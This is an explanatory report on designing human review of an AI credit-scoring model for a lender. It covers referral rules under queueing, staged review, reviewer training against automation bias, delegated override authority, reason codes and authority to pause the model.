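Another question is whether the lender should refer fewer cases when its reviewers are busy. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a version of this problem, in which a platform chooses which posts its limited staff will review and in what order. Earlier models had assumed that a human answer arrives immediately at a fixed cost. Saketos and colleagues found that when cases wait in a queue, the best rule is to refer a case if the expected cost of the model's error is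 greater than the cost of review, including the delay it causes for later cases.

In the main experiments, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a review 0.25 and each waiting case 0.03 per round. If experts could clear every case immediately, the best rule would refer any type of question on which the model is less than 75% accurate. But the experts finish a case in only 35% of rounds, while a new question arrives every round. Under these conditions, the threshold never rises above about 69%, and it falls as the queue grows. Ignoring the queue did no harm when the experts could keep up, but it generally led to a much higher total penalty when they could not.

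This rule is a sound way to minimise total cost, but it can be unfair, because two applicants with identical files could be treated differently if one applied in a quiet week. It would also hide understaffing, since a smaller pool would lead the system to refer fewer cases and no backlog would build up to reveal the shortage. The study also assumes that experts are always right, which makes review look better than it is. A lender could reasonably use such a rule for optional referrals, but not for appeals that the law entitles people to, which come with deadlines.

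### Review that thins in stages

An organisation can also start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this in a pilot that lets Doctronic's AI system renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Accounts of the pilot's stages differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review of the first 250 patients and later review of the next 1,000. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Counting by drug class takes more physicians' time, but it prevents a good record on blood pressure drugs from reducing the review of antidepressants. The pilot was announced in January 2026, and a physician was still reviewing every refill in April, according to the Utah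 Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a reply to a letter urging the state to suspend the programme.

A first stage of this size can find common faults but will usually miss rare ones. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, the first 250 cases have only about a 22% chance of containing one. Even 1,250 cases have a 29% chance of containing none. Reviewers have to find the remaining faults through the later random sample, which may take a long time if the sample is small. As well as setting the number of cases, the organisation should decide in advance what error rate would stop it from moving to the next stage.

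Under staged review, the lender needs its largest pool of reviewers when a model is new. The EDPS recommends that organisations reconsider their oversight whenever they update a system, so a major new version of the credit model might send the lender back to the first stage. If it had already cut its pool to suit the last stage, it would then have too few reviewers.

### Matching cases to reviewers

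Reviewers are better at some kinds of cases than others. Suppose that half of the cases a lender refers involve self-employed applicants and half involve salaried ones. Reviewer A is right on 95% of the self-employed cases and 90% of the salaried ones. Reviewer B is right on 75% and 88%. A is better at both, but can take only half of the work. If the lender assigns cases at random, the two reviewers will be right on 87% of them overall. If it sends the self-employed cases to A and the salaried ones to B, that rises to 91.5%.

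Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general form of this result for people or models that each have a fixed share of the work. The best rule gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price", which reflects how scarce their time is. If the shadow price of A's time is 10 percentage points, A keeps a self-employed case because A's adjusted score is 85 and B's is 75. A salaried case goes to B, who scores 88 against A's adjusted 80.

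Nobody knows these accuracies at the start, so the method learns them from results. It also assigns fewer cases to anyone who has recently had more than their share. Wu and colleagues tested it on image, text and tabular data, mostly with pairs of models, though one pair was a person and an image classifier. Matching beat random assignment at every division of the work they tried. In a test on bank data, assigning cases in batches of 100 was slightly better than assigning them one at a time, which suggests that the lender could allocate cases once or twice a day.

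The main obstacle for a lender is slow or missing feedback. The method assumes that the right answer arrives straight after each decision, but a loan can take years to default, and the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender would have to estimate its reviewers' accuracy another way, such as with test cases that have known answers. People also change more than models do. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method for a pool whose members come and go. Its example is clinicians who work in shifts and may become less accurate as they tire.

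Specialisation also makes cases wait longer, because one team can have a queue while another has nothing to do. If the lender splits its 20 reviewers into four specialist teams of five, each with a quarter of the work, Erlang's formula gives an average wait of about 19 minutes, compared with 2.5 minutes for the shared pool. A common compromise is to train everyone on ordinary cases and offer the difficult ones to the specialists first.

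### Running the pool

The lender can employ its reviewers or buy reviews from a contractor. A contractor can add people quickly and has some distance from the managers who made the original decision. But a contractor paid per case gains from working fast. A contractor's staff may also lack access to the lender's files or the authority to change a decision. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance on AI, the ICO expects organisations that outsource reviews to check that the contractor does them as directed and at the right stage.

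The ICO also expects each reviewer to have a "manageable caseload". The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and mandatory breaks for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. Neither gives a number for the workload, so the lender has to derive one. At 25 minutes a review and 93.5 hours a month, each reviewer can do about 224 reviews a month, or 11 on a typical working day.

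A cap on each reviewer's caseload protects the time for each case only if the lender has decided what happens to cases above the cap. They can wait or go to a reserve of trained staff from other departments. Without such a decision, a supervisor will probably ask reviewers to exceed the cap.

The EDPS also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks so that they don't fall into habits. This makes it harder to specialise, since a reviewer who moves every month never becomes an expert on self-employed income. Rotating reviewers between ordinary reviews, second reviews and appeals within one subject would keep some of the benefits of both. For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review each case independently, with a set procedure for disagreements. If every loan refusal counts as high-stakes, the lender falls well short of that standard, because it repeats only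 10% of reviews.

Reserve capacity matters most when the model fails. The ICO suggests a fallback, such as switching to partly or fully manual processing while developers fix the fault. The lender's 20 reviewers can handle about 4,500 cases a month, which is 9% of its normal volume. If the lender had to turn the model off, it would need either many more trained people or a plan to lend more slowly.

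### What reviewers cost

Official estimates cover little of the cost of human review. The ICO's draft impact assessment for its new guidance on automated decisions, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), estimates that reading the guidance will cost each organisation £111 and that 44,000 UK businesses use automated decision-making, which implies a total of about £4.9 million. The ICO lists fairness testing, record-keeping and handling people's requests as continuing costs, but it doesn't estimate these or the cost of reviewers' time. It reasons that most of these costs come from the legislation and would exist without the guidance. That is reasonable for an assessment of guidance, but it means deployers can't use the figures to budget for human review.

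The lender can estimate its own review costs. If a reviewer costs $80,000 a year with overheads, 20 reviewers cost $1.6 million a year, or about $33 for each referred case and $2.67 for each of the lender's 600,000 annual decisions. Cutting the pool to 12 would save $640,000 a year, but reviewers would have about 10 minutes less for each case if the lender still cleared them all.

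## What should reviewers be taught, and does training work?

The lender pays about $33 per referred case for reviewers who can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. To do that, they need to know about credit, the model's known failures, how machine advice sways judgement, and the limits of their own authority.

### Four things to learn

Knowledge of the subject gives partial protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, breaks down the mammogram experiment's results by radiologists' experience. When the AI system's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on teaching questions. When participants saw a wrong answer from the AI system, the tutors were wrong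 66% of the time and the online recruits 75.5%. The more expert group did better in both studies but was still wrong more than half the time.

Reviewers also need to know how their tool fails, because a general warning gives them little to act on. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. A credit reviewer who knows the model misreads seasonal income can check the bank statements for seasonal income. She may not learn about this flaw on the job, since even physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions, according to *Doctors vs. Algorithms*.

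AI advice can make people less accurate and more confident. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which people could consult an AI system that gave wrong answers. The share who said "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for correct answers barely helped.

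The opposite mistake is also common. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that about 75% of studies on the topic find that people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that experts do this most. Training that only teaches distrust of the AI could therefore make an experienced credit reviewer's decisions worse.

Finally, reviewers need to know what they may change and where to send everything else. If a reviewer at the lender notices that the model has approved a loan the applicant cannot afford, she cannot refuse it herself and needs to know who has that authority.

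### A programme for the lender

In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) argues that organisations should set the qualifications, skills and performance standards they expect of reviewers, and assess reviewers against them. The EDPS checklist recommends a competency matrix, which lists what each role requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from hiring. The manager who reviews individual applicants learns to assess their fit for the job and to use the AI system as support. A technician learns to read the system's benchmarks, and a compliance officer learns to assess fairness. The lender's matrix could look like this.

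| | Reviewer | Appeals reviewer | Team leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Work out income from bank statements and pay records | Weigh new evidence from the applicant | Settle disputed files and explain the standard |
| The model | Recognise its known errors in a file | Explain why its result was right or wrong in this case | Spot new kinds of error across many files |
| Effects of machine advice | Form a view before relying on the recommendation | Set aside the earlier decision as well as the model's | Notice when the team follows the model too readily |
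| Authority | Approve refused loans within the limit and refer the rest | Reverse a refusal the lender has already sent | Ask for the model to be paused |

Before hiring reviewers, the lender can ask candidates to decide old applications without the model. This shows whether they know enough about credit and gives the lender a record of their unaided accuracy to compare with later results.

New reviewers would then practise on known failures. The EDPS recommends such exercises, along with mandatory initial training on what the system can and cannot do. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests that clinicians make their own assessment first, check for contradictions, and train with deliberately wrong recommendations. The lender could use 40 old files, 12 of them with a wrong recommendation. Each reviewer would write down a decision,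 see the model's recommendation, make a final decision and then learn the right answer. If a reviewer's first decision was right and her final one wrong, the trainer knows that the recommendation misled her.

The test at the end needs one pass mark for the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches, and another for false overrides, which are overrides of correct outputs. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error but also make 28 false overrides. The lender might require a reviewer to catch at least 9 of the 12 errors and make no more than 3 false overrides.

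Even so, 12 errors is a small sample. A reviewer who catches only 60% of errors in the long run has a 23% chance of catching at least 9 of the 12. With 24 errors and a requirement to catch 18, her chance falls to 10%.

The EDPS also warns that a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. Suppose the old version of the credit model misread self-employed income, and a new version fixes this but misreads rental income. Reviewers trained on the old version would keep correcting the self-employed figures and miss the rental errors. The lender should therefore prepare new practice files before it switches versions, and run refreshers that use recent mistakes. The EDPS recommends a refresher on oversight for top management too.

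### Calibration and agreement

Reviewers who pass the same test can still apply different standards. In a calibration session, they decide the same cases separately and then compare their answers and reasons. An hour-long session for the lender's 20 reviewers takes as much staff time as 48 reviews.

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, but it can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose reviewers A and B both review the same 100 refused applications.

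| | B approves | B upholds refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A upholds refusal | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 cases. But each of them upholds 85% of refusals, so they would often agree even if they never opened a file. By chance, they would both uphold 72.25% of cases (0.85 × 0.85) and both approve 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15), which makes 74.5% in total. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

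kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If A and B had each approved five applications but never the same one, they would still have agreed on 90 cases, but kappa would have been about −0.05. Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers, so for larger groups the lender could use Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic.

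None of these figures measures whether the reviewers were right. Kappa would still be 0.61 even if 12 of the 80 refusals that both reviewers upheld were wrong because the model had misread the applicants' income. If a calibration session taught everyone the same mistake, kappa would go up. If both reviewers upheld all 100 refusals, they would agree perfectly, but kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

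The lender can measure accuracy only on cases with known answers, and some decisions have no known answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that only another legal procedure can assess the outcome of a legal procedure, and that in hiring, the developer's measure of fairness may differ from what discrimination law requires. The lender can check whether the model added up an applicant's income correctly, but whether someone with irregular earnings can afford a loan may be a matter of judgement. In such cases, reviewers can compare their reasons and agree on a standard, but a high kappa will only show that they apply it consistently.

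### Practice on failures

Researchers have tried many ways to help people rely on AI systems to the right degree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this work, describes the results as mixed. The idea of exposing people to a machine's failures comes from older research on industrial automation.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice.

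In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% failed to respond in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures during practice. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. By then the first group had also experienced a failure, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had from practice.

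But the training did not help with wrong advice. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The training had included missed alarms but no false diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had experienced false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more when there was no alarm. This suggests that practice on misread income may do little to help the lender's reviewers notice a different kind of error, such as the model mixing up two applicants with the same name.

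Thorough checking did not always help either. About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. The students were tested in the same session as the training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

Practice on failures can also make people too suspicious. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) randomly varied how often an AI tool made mistakes as participants watched it draw diagrams. People who saw more errors were then willing to pay less to use it. This is sensible if the errors they saw reflect the tool's real performance. But the lender's 40 practice files have a 30% error rate. If the real rate is 3%, the trainer should tell reviewers, or they may start overriding good recommendations.

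### AI literacy courses

General AI literacy courses explain how AI systems work, what their limits are and how to use them. They are easier to buy than a set of practice cases for one tool, and they fit the EU's literacy duty. Since July 2026, that duty has not required staff to reach any particular level, according to *El AI Act te exige formar en IA desde febrero* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

A very short course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect advice in a randomised experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. The participants were 36 Estonian school students aged 18 and 19. One group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, while the other read only a brief general introduction. Both groups then worked on eight maths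 puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. They also rejected 36.8% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1%, which was a statistically significant difference. Across all eight puzzles, they made the wrong choice about whether to use the advice 43% of the time, compared with 38% for the other group. Yet they felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

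Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. They also cite Chiang and Yin, who in 2021 reduced over-reliance by warning people that a model performed worse on unfamiliar data. The warning may have worked partly because it described a specific weakness.

Longer training with practice changed pupils' behaviour in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models fail, with exercises in judging and improving questions and answers. Two days later, they and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to ask it for each problem, and half of the suggestions left out important information.

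Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor suggestions, while the control group accepted 66.7%. The groups did not differ reliably on the good suggestions, so the workshop had not simply made pupils reject more. After accepting a poor suggestion, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group.

The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomly, and they had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Schoolchildren using a chatbot also differ greatly from loan officers using a credit model. Still, of the training experiments described here, this study has the longest known gap between training and an effect on behaviour, and that gap is only two days.

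Neither experiment suggests that an organisation can judge a course by asking people what they learned. In the French study, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge did not reliably predict what they did. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who trained by playing the part of a language model scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but not significantly higher on recognising AI persuasion.

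### The dispute over the physician trial

Critics of AI literacy courses often cite a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

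Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases had errors, the drop on those cases was probably nearer 28 points.

Patel, a physician who writes a newsletter on AI in health care, concluded from the trial: "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." On this view, courses teach people what to do, but automation bias affects whether they do it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, supports this view, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

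The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. It can't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. Patel also describes the gap as the effect of exposure to AI, although both groups had access to ChatGPT and the difference was in the errors.

Defenders of AI literacy reply that untrained people would do worse. *Promises and challenges of artificial intelligence in haematological diagnostics* argues that without training, clinicians may misinterpret even a well-explained output. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* suggests that AI literacy affects whether people keep thinking after relying on an AI system, for example by checking its answer against clinical guidelines.

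Their most striking evidence is another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Among 58 physicians trained in AI, those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%. The abstract concludes that there is a "critical need for AI education". But this trial had no untrained group either, so it measures the benefit of access to the model, not of training. The model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, which suggests that trained people still failed to take some good advice.

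Observational evidence doesn't settle whether training works. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* found that nurses at one Romanian centre who knew more about the law on AI were more likely to use a warning system as procedure required. Nurses with earlier training also did so more often, but this link weakened after the researchers adjusted for knowledge. The training may have worked by improving knowledge, or knowledgeable nurses may have been more likely to have taken it.

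On the evidence so far, the critics are right about short, general courses. Longer courses still need an experiment that randomly assigns working reviewers to take a course or not, gives them a mixture of right and wrong advice, and tests them again months later. Xiong's (2026) trial in China, *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, has some of these features. It was registered as a study of 480 vocational students in 24 classes. Some classes had four weekly sessions on a five-step method for making decisions, with less help each time, and the students were later tested without help. The registry entry was made after the study ended but gives no results.

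On-screen cues can help people who are already trained. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied 72 AI-trained physicians. Half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The lender might be able to use similar cues in ordinary reviews, but Colorado's ban on automated help would probably rule out the traffic light on appeals.

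### Loss of skill

Even a well-trained reviewer may get worse at deciding without the model if she rarely has to. In experiments reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), people who had used the most automated of several aids had trouble returning to manual work. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that researchers had documented a loss of skill among endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy. Haematologists have raised the same concern about identifying blood cells under a microscope.

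This evidence comes from simulations and medicine, and skills in lending may fade faster or more slowly. But a reviewer needs the skill to work without the model in order to notice when it is wrong, and the whole pool of reviewers needs that skill if the lender ever has to turn the model off.

The EDPS recommends testing reviewers periodically without the system. Every three months, the lender could give each of its 20 reviewers 20 old files with no recommendation attached and compare the results with their entry tests. If accuracy fell from 90% to 84%, each reviewer would make about one more mistake on average, which could be bad luck, but the 24 extra mistakes across all 400 files would be much harder to explain by chance. At 25 minutes a file, the test would take about 167 hours, or 3% of the pool's review time for the quarter.

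Reviewers can also keep in practice by deciding some live cases before they see the recommendation. This is most useful for people the lender hired after it introduced the model, who may never have decided loans on their own.

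## Who may override, and how is that authority delegated?

A reviewer who has kept her skills can recognise a bad recommendation, but she can change it only if the lender has given her that power. The power to lend starts with the board of directors, which works with its executives to pass parts of it down to named roles in a written chain called a delegation of authority. Banks have the longest experience of this, because their loan officers were disagreeing with credit scores decades before most organisations used AI.

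### Overrides in banking

A credit-scoring model gives each applicant a score, and the lender approves people at or above a cut-off. A low-side override approves someone below the cut-off, while a high-side override refuses someone at or above it. The lender loses money on a mistaken low-side override when the borrower defaults, but it rarely finds out about a mistaken high-side override, which denies an applicant a loan she qualified for.

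US bank supervisors have mostly worried that staff override too often. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among the improper practices its examiners had found, and told banks to track how overridden loans performed (*Credit Scoring Models*, 1997). The scoring chapter (2007) of the credit card lending examination manual from the FDIC, another bank regulator, similarly calls for "considerable caution" if the scoring system works well, because a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off. It allows for a temporary rise when a bank moves to a new system that staff do not yet trust. Examiners check the number and types of overrides, whether management reviews reports on them, and whether they affect losses.

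According to the same manual, a score will be wrong if the credit report behind it is wrong. A reviewer can therefore change a result without disagreeing with the model. If she finds that the report lists a paid debt as unpaid, she can correct the record and run the model again. If she has a signed job offer that the model never received, she is adding information. But if she has only the facts the model used and considers the applicant a better risk than the score indicates, she is replacing the model's assessment with her own. The supervisors' warnings apply most strongly to this last case.

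Lenders now have less federal guidance on this subject. The OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin in April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026), and the new guidance issued the same day does not discuss overrides of individual decisions. The FDIC's *Credit Card Lending*, a guide for examiners that predates the change, names the credit card manual as their primary reference.

### From the board to the reviewer

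The lender might delegate override authority in four steps. The board decides how much credit risk the company will take and approves a policy that lets people override the model. It also gives the chief risk officer authority over all consumer loans, which go up to $50,000. The chief risk officer creates a credit committee, which sets a limit for each role. The head of lending operations then appoints people who have passed the reviewers' test.

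People can delegate only the authority they hold, and they remain accountable for how others use it. The EDPS checklist recommends stating the power to override explicitly in the reviewer's task description, so that she doesn't have to infer it from a policy she may not have read. The limits set in the software also have to match the policy. If the policy lets a reviewer approve $15,000 but the software blocks anything above $10,000, her limit in practice is $10,000.

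A delegation matrix puts the result on one page.

| Role | Approve what the model refused | Refuse what the model approved | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Up to $15,000 | No, but may hold the loan for one working day and refer it | Not needed within the limit |
| Team leader | Up to $50,000 | Up to $50,000 | Must agree to every refusal, and to approvals above $25,000 |
| Appeals reviewer | Up to $50,000 | No | Not needed; a colleague checks a sample afterwards |
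| Credit committee | Groups of cases that share a fault | Groups of cases that share a fault | Majority vote |

The reviewer cannot refuse a loan the AI has approved, because that kind of override does the most harm to applicants and leaves the least evidence of a mistake. She can still hold a loan that looks unaffordable until a team leader reviews it.

Appeals reviewers have override authority up to the full $50,000 because a lower limit would leave some applicants with a reviewer who could not change the outcome, which Colorado's statute doesn't allow. For the same reason, the matrix does not require a second signature on appeals. If a colleague could veto the reviewer's decision, an applicant could argue that the reviewer had no real authority to make it.

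The committee can use its power over groups of cases to correct faults that reviewers would otherwise have to correct one case at a time. If the model misread seasonal income in 600 applications, the committee can reopen all 600, including those of people who never complained.

### Reason codes

A reason code is a short label the reviewer picks when she decides a case, so the lender can count the reasons people disagree with the model. The lender can also use the codes to set how much evidence each kind of override needs.

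| Code | Direction | Evidence on file |
|---|---|---|
| Data wrong or out of date | Either | The corrected record; run the model again |
| Income misread | Either | Bank statements and the reviewer's own calculation |
| Information the model did not have | Either | The document, such as a job offer |
| Suspected fraud or mistaken identity | Refusal only | Referral to the fraud team |
| Same facts, different judgement | Approval only | Written reasons and a team leader's agreement |
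| Other | Either | A sentence of explanation |

Reviewers can use the last judgement code only for approvals, because US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, and "the reviewer disagreed with the model" would not be one. The list includes an "other" code because the Polish counsellors had no code for homelessness and picked an inaccurate one. If reviewers use "other" often, the list needs a new code.

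Codes can also discourage overrides, as the typed justification did in Poland. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPS checklist, warns that an extra burden on disagreement can turn a recommendation into the decision in high-volume work. The lender can reduce the imbalance by also asking for a code when reviewers agree. At 15 seconds each, codes for all 4,400 monthly reviews would take about 18 hours, or 1% of the pool's review time.

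### The case for narrow authority

Some bankers would give reviewers much less power than this. BankersOnline, a trade site, argued in an older article that a properly developed scoring system should be more effective than a loan officer's judgement, and that overrides invite discrimination even when nobody intends it. Its example is an officer who overrides the refusal of a 37-year-old white male applicant because he feels he knows him, but might not do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with the same score.

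This is a serious objection to overrides based on judgement. It has less force against the correction of errors, since a model can treat two people consistently and still be wrong about both because of bad data. But favouritism can affect corrections too, if a reviewer looks harder for mistakes in the files of people she likes. *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, from the compliance software vendor Asurity, recommends testing high-side and low-side overrides separately, and checking how often each demographic group gets an exception and how large the exceptions are. A lender that looked only at the total could miss one group getting most of the favourable overrides and another getting most of the unfavourable ones.

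Fraud is another reason for limits. A reviewer who can approve refused loans on her own can approve one for a friend or in return for a bribe. The $15,000 limit applies only to each loan, and five such loans a month would come to $75,000. The lender therefore also needs software that assigns cases at random, a ban on reviewers deciding the cases of people they know, and an alert when one reviewer's monthly total is far above her colleagues'.

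A fixed quota on overrides would be a poor way to achieve the same thing. If the model developed a fault in the third week of the month, reviewers who had used up their quota would have to let the errors through. When the number of overrides is unusually high, someone should check both the cases and the model, since either could be the cause. According to DLA Piper, a system that often needs people to step in may be unsuitable for the job.

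### Settling disagreements

The EDPS checklist recommends a formal process for resolving disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence. The process should include a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management.

At the lender, two reviewers who reach different answers would first exchange their reasons in writing. If they still disagree, the team leader decides within one working day. A dispute about what the policy means goes to the credit committee, because a team leader's answer would bind only one team. A suspected fault in the model goes to the people who validate it. The loan stays on hold in the meantime, so that the model's decision doesn't take effect simply because the review is delayed.

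None of this helps if the team leader is the one blocking overrides. Some managers in Poland reportedly prohibited overrides that the rules allowed, and a counsellor who wanted to escalate would presumably have had to go through the same managers. Reviewers therefore need a second escalation route outside their own line of management, such as compliance or internal audit. The log should also record when a manager reverses a reviewer's override, with the manager's own reason code. Otherwise, it will look as if the reviewer agreed with the model.

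### Stopping the model

An override changes one decision, but the fault that led to that decision may also affect many others. The EDPS recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets the people who supervise a system pause or halt the whole system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic problem.

If the lender stopped the model completely, its reviewers could handle only 9% of normal volume. It might therefore let team leaders request a pause but leave the decision to a duty executive. That falls short of what the EDPS recommends, and it can fail if the executive is unavailable or hopes that the problem will go away. During any delay, the model would keep deciding about 300 applications an hour, assuming they arrive during office hours. The lender could come much closer to the recommendation with a rule that the pause starts automatically unless the executive refuses it, with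 written reasons, within an hour.

A partial pause is often enough. For example, if a fault affects only self-employed applicants, the lender can send their applications to reviewers and leave the model running for everyone else. DLA Piper suggests the contract with the developer should also specify who may pause the system and how quickly, because a lender that runs the model on the developer's servers may not be able to pause it directly.

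Restarting an AI system should take more evidence than stopping it. The person who approves the restart should not be a manager whose sales targets are harder to meet because of the pause.

### Effective challenge

After a pause, someone has to get the model fixed. Bank supervisors call this kind of work "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can find a model's weaknesses and bring about changes. In SR 11-7, its 2011 letter on model risk, the Federal Reserve wrote that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

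On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, a letter whose cover note is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The attached text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of challenge but defines it differently. Challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence" to effect change. The definition no longer mentions incentives, though the guidance still gives misaligned incentives between the teams that develop and validate models as an example of a conflict of interest. It also gives the rigour of validation more weight than organisational structure, which leaves banks freer to decide where the validators sit.

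The new guidance gives less support to anyone inside a bank who wants more independence. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. Regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models such as the lender's, but not generative or agentic AI.

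Effective challenge concerns the model, while a loan reviewer deals with single cases, but the reason codes that reviewers record can reveal problems with the model. If reviewers record 60 cases of misread seasonal income in a month, the validation team has evidence to take to the developer. The lender has to name someone to receive that evidence who has enough standing to insist on a correction.

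### Formal and real authority

A reviewer can have every power in the matrix and still leave most decisions to the model. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they often followed the tool.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects, some of them disastrous, and each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate does, she accepts his proposal, because their interests partly overlap and a random choice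 could be disastrous. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

Here the reviewer is the superior and the credit model is the subordinate. Suppose the model is right on 80% of referred cases, while a reviewer who has seen only the summary screen would be right on 65%. A reviewer who hasn't had time to work through the file does better to follow the model. If reviewers have time to work through 60% of the files, they have real authority over 2,400 of the 4,000 cases referred each month. If the lender halves their time and they get through only 30%, that falls to 1,200, and the model effectively decides the other 2,800 even though the matrix hasn't changed.

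This explanation differs from automation bias because the reviewer is making no error of reasoning. Warning her about excessive trust would only make her decisions worse on the files she has not read. Aghion and Tirole's model also shows why overlap of interests matters. If the developer trained the credit model only to predict default, a reviewer who follows it adopts that aim, regardless of the lender's policy on fairness.

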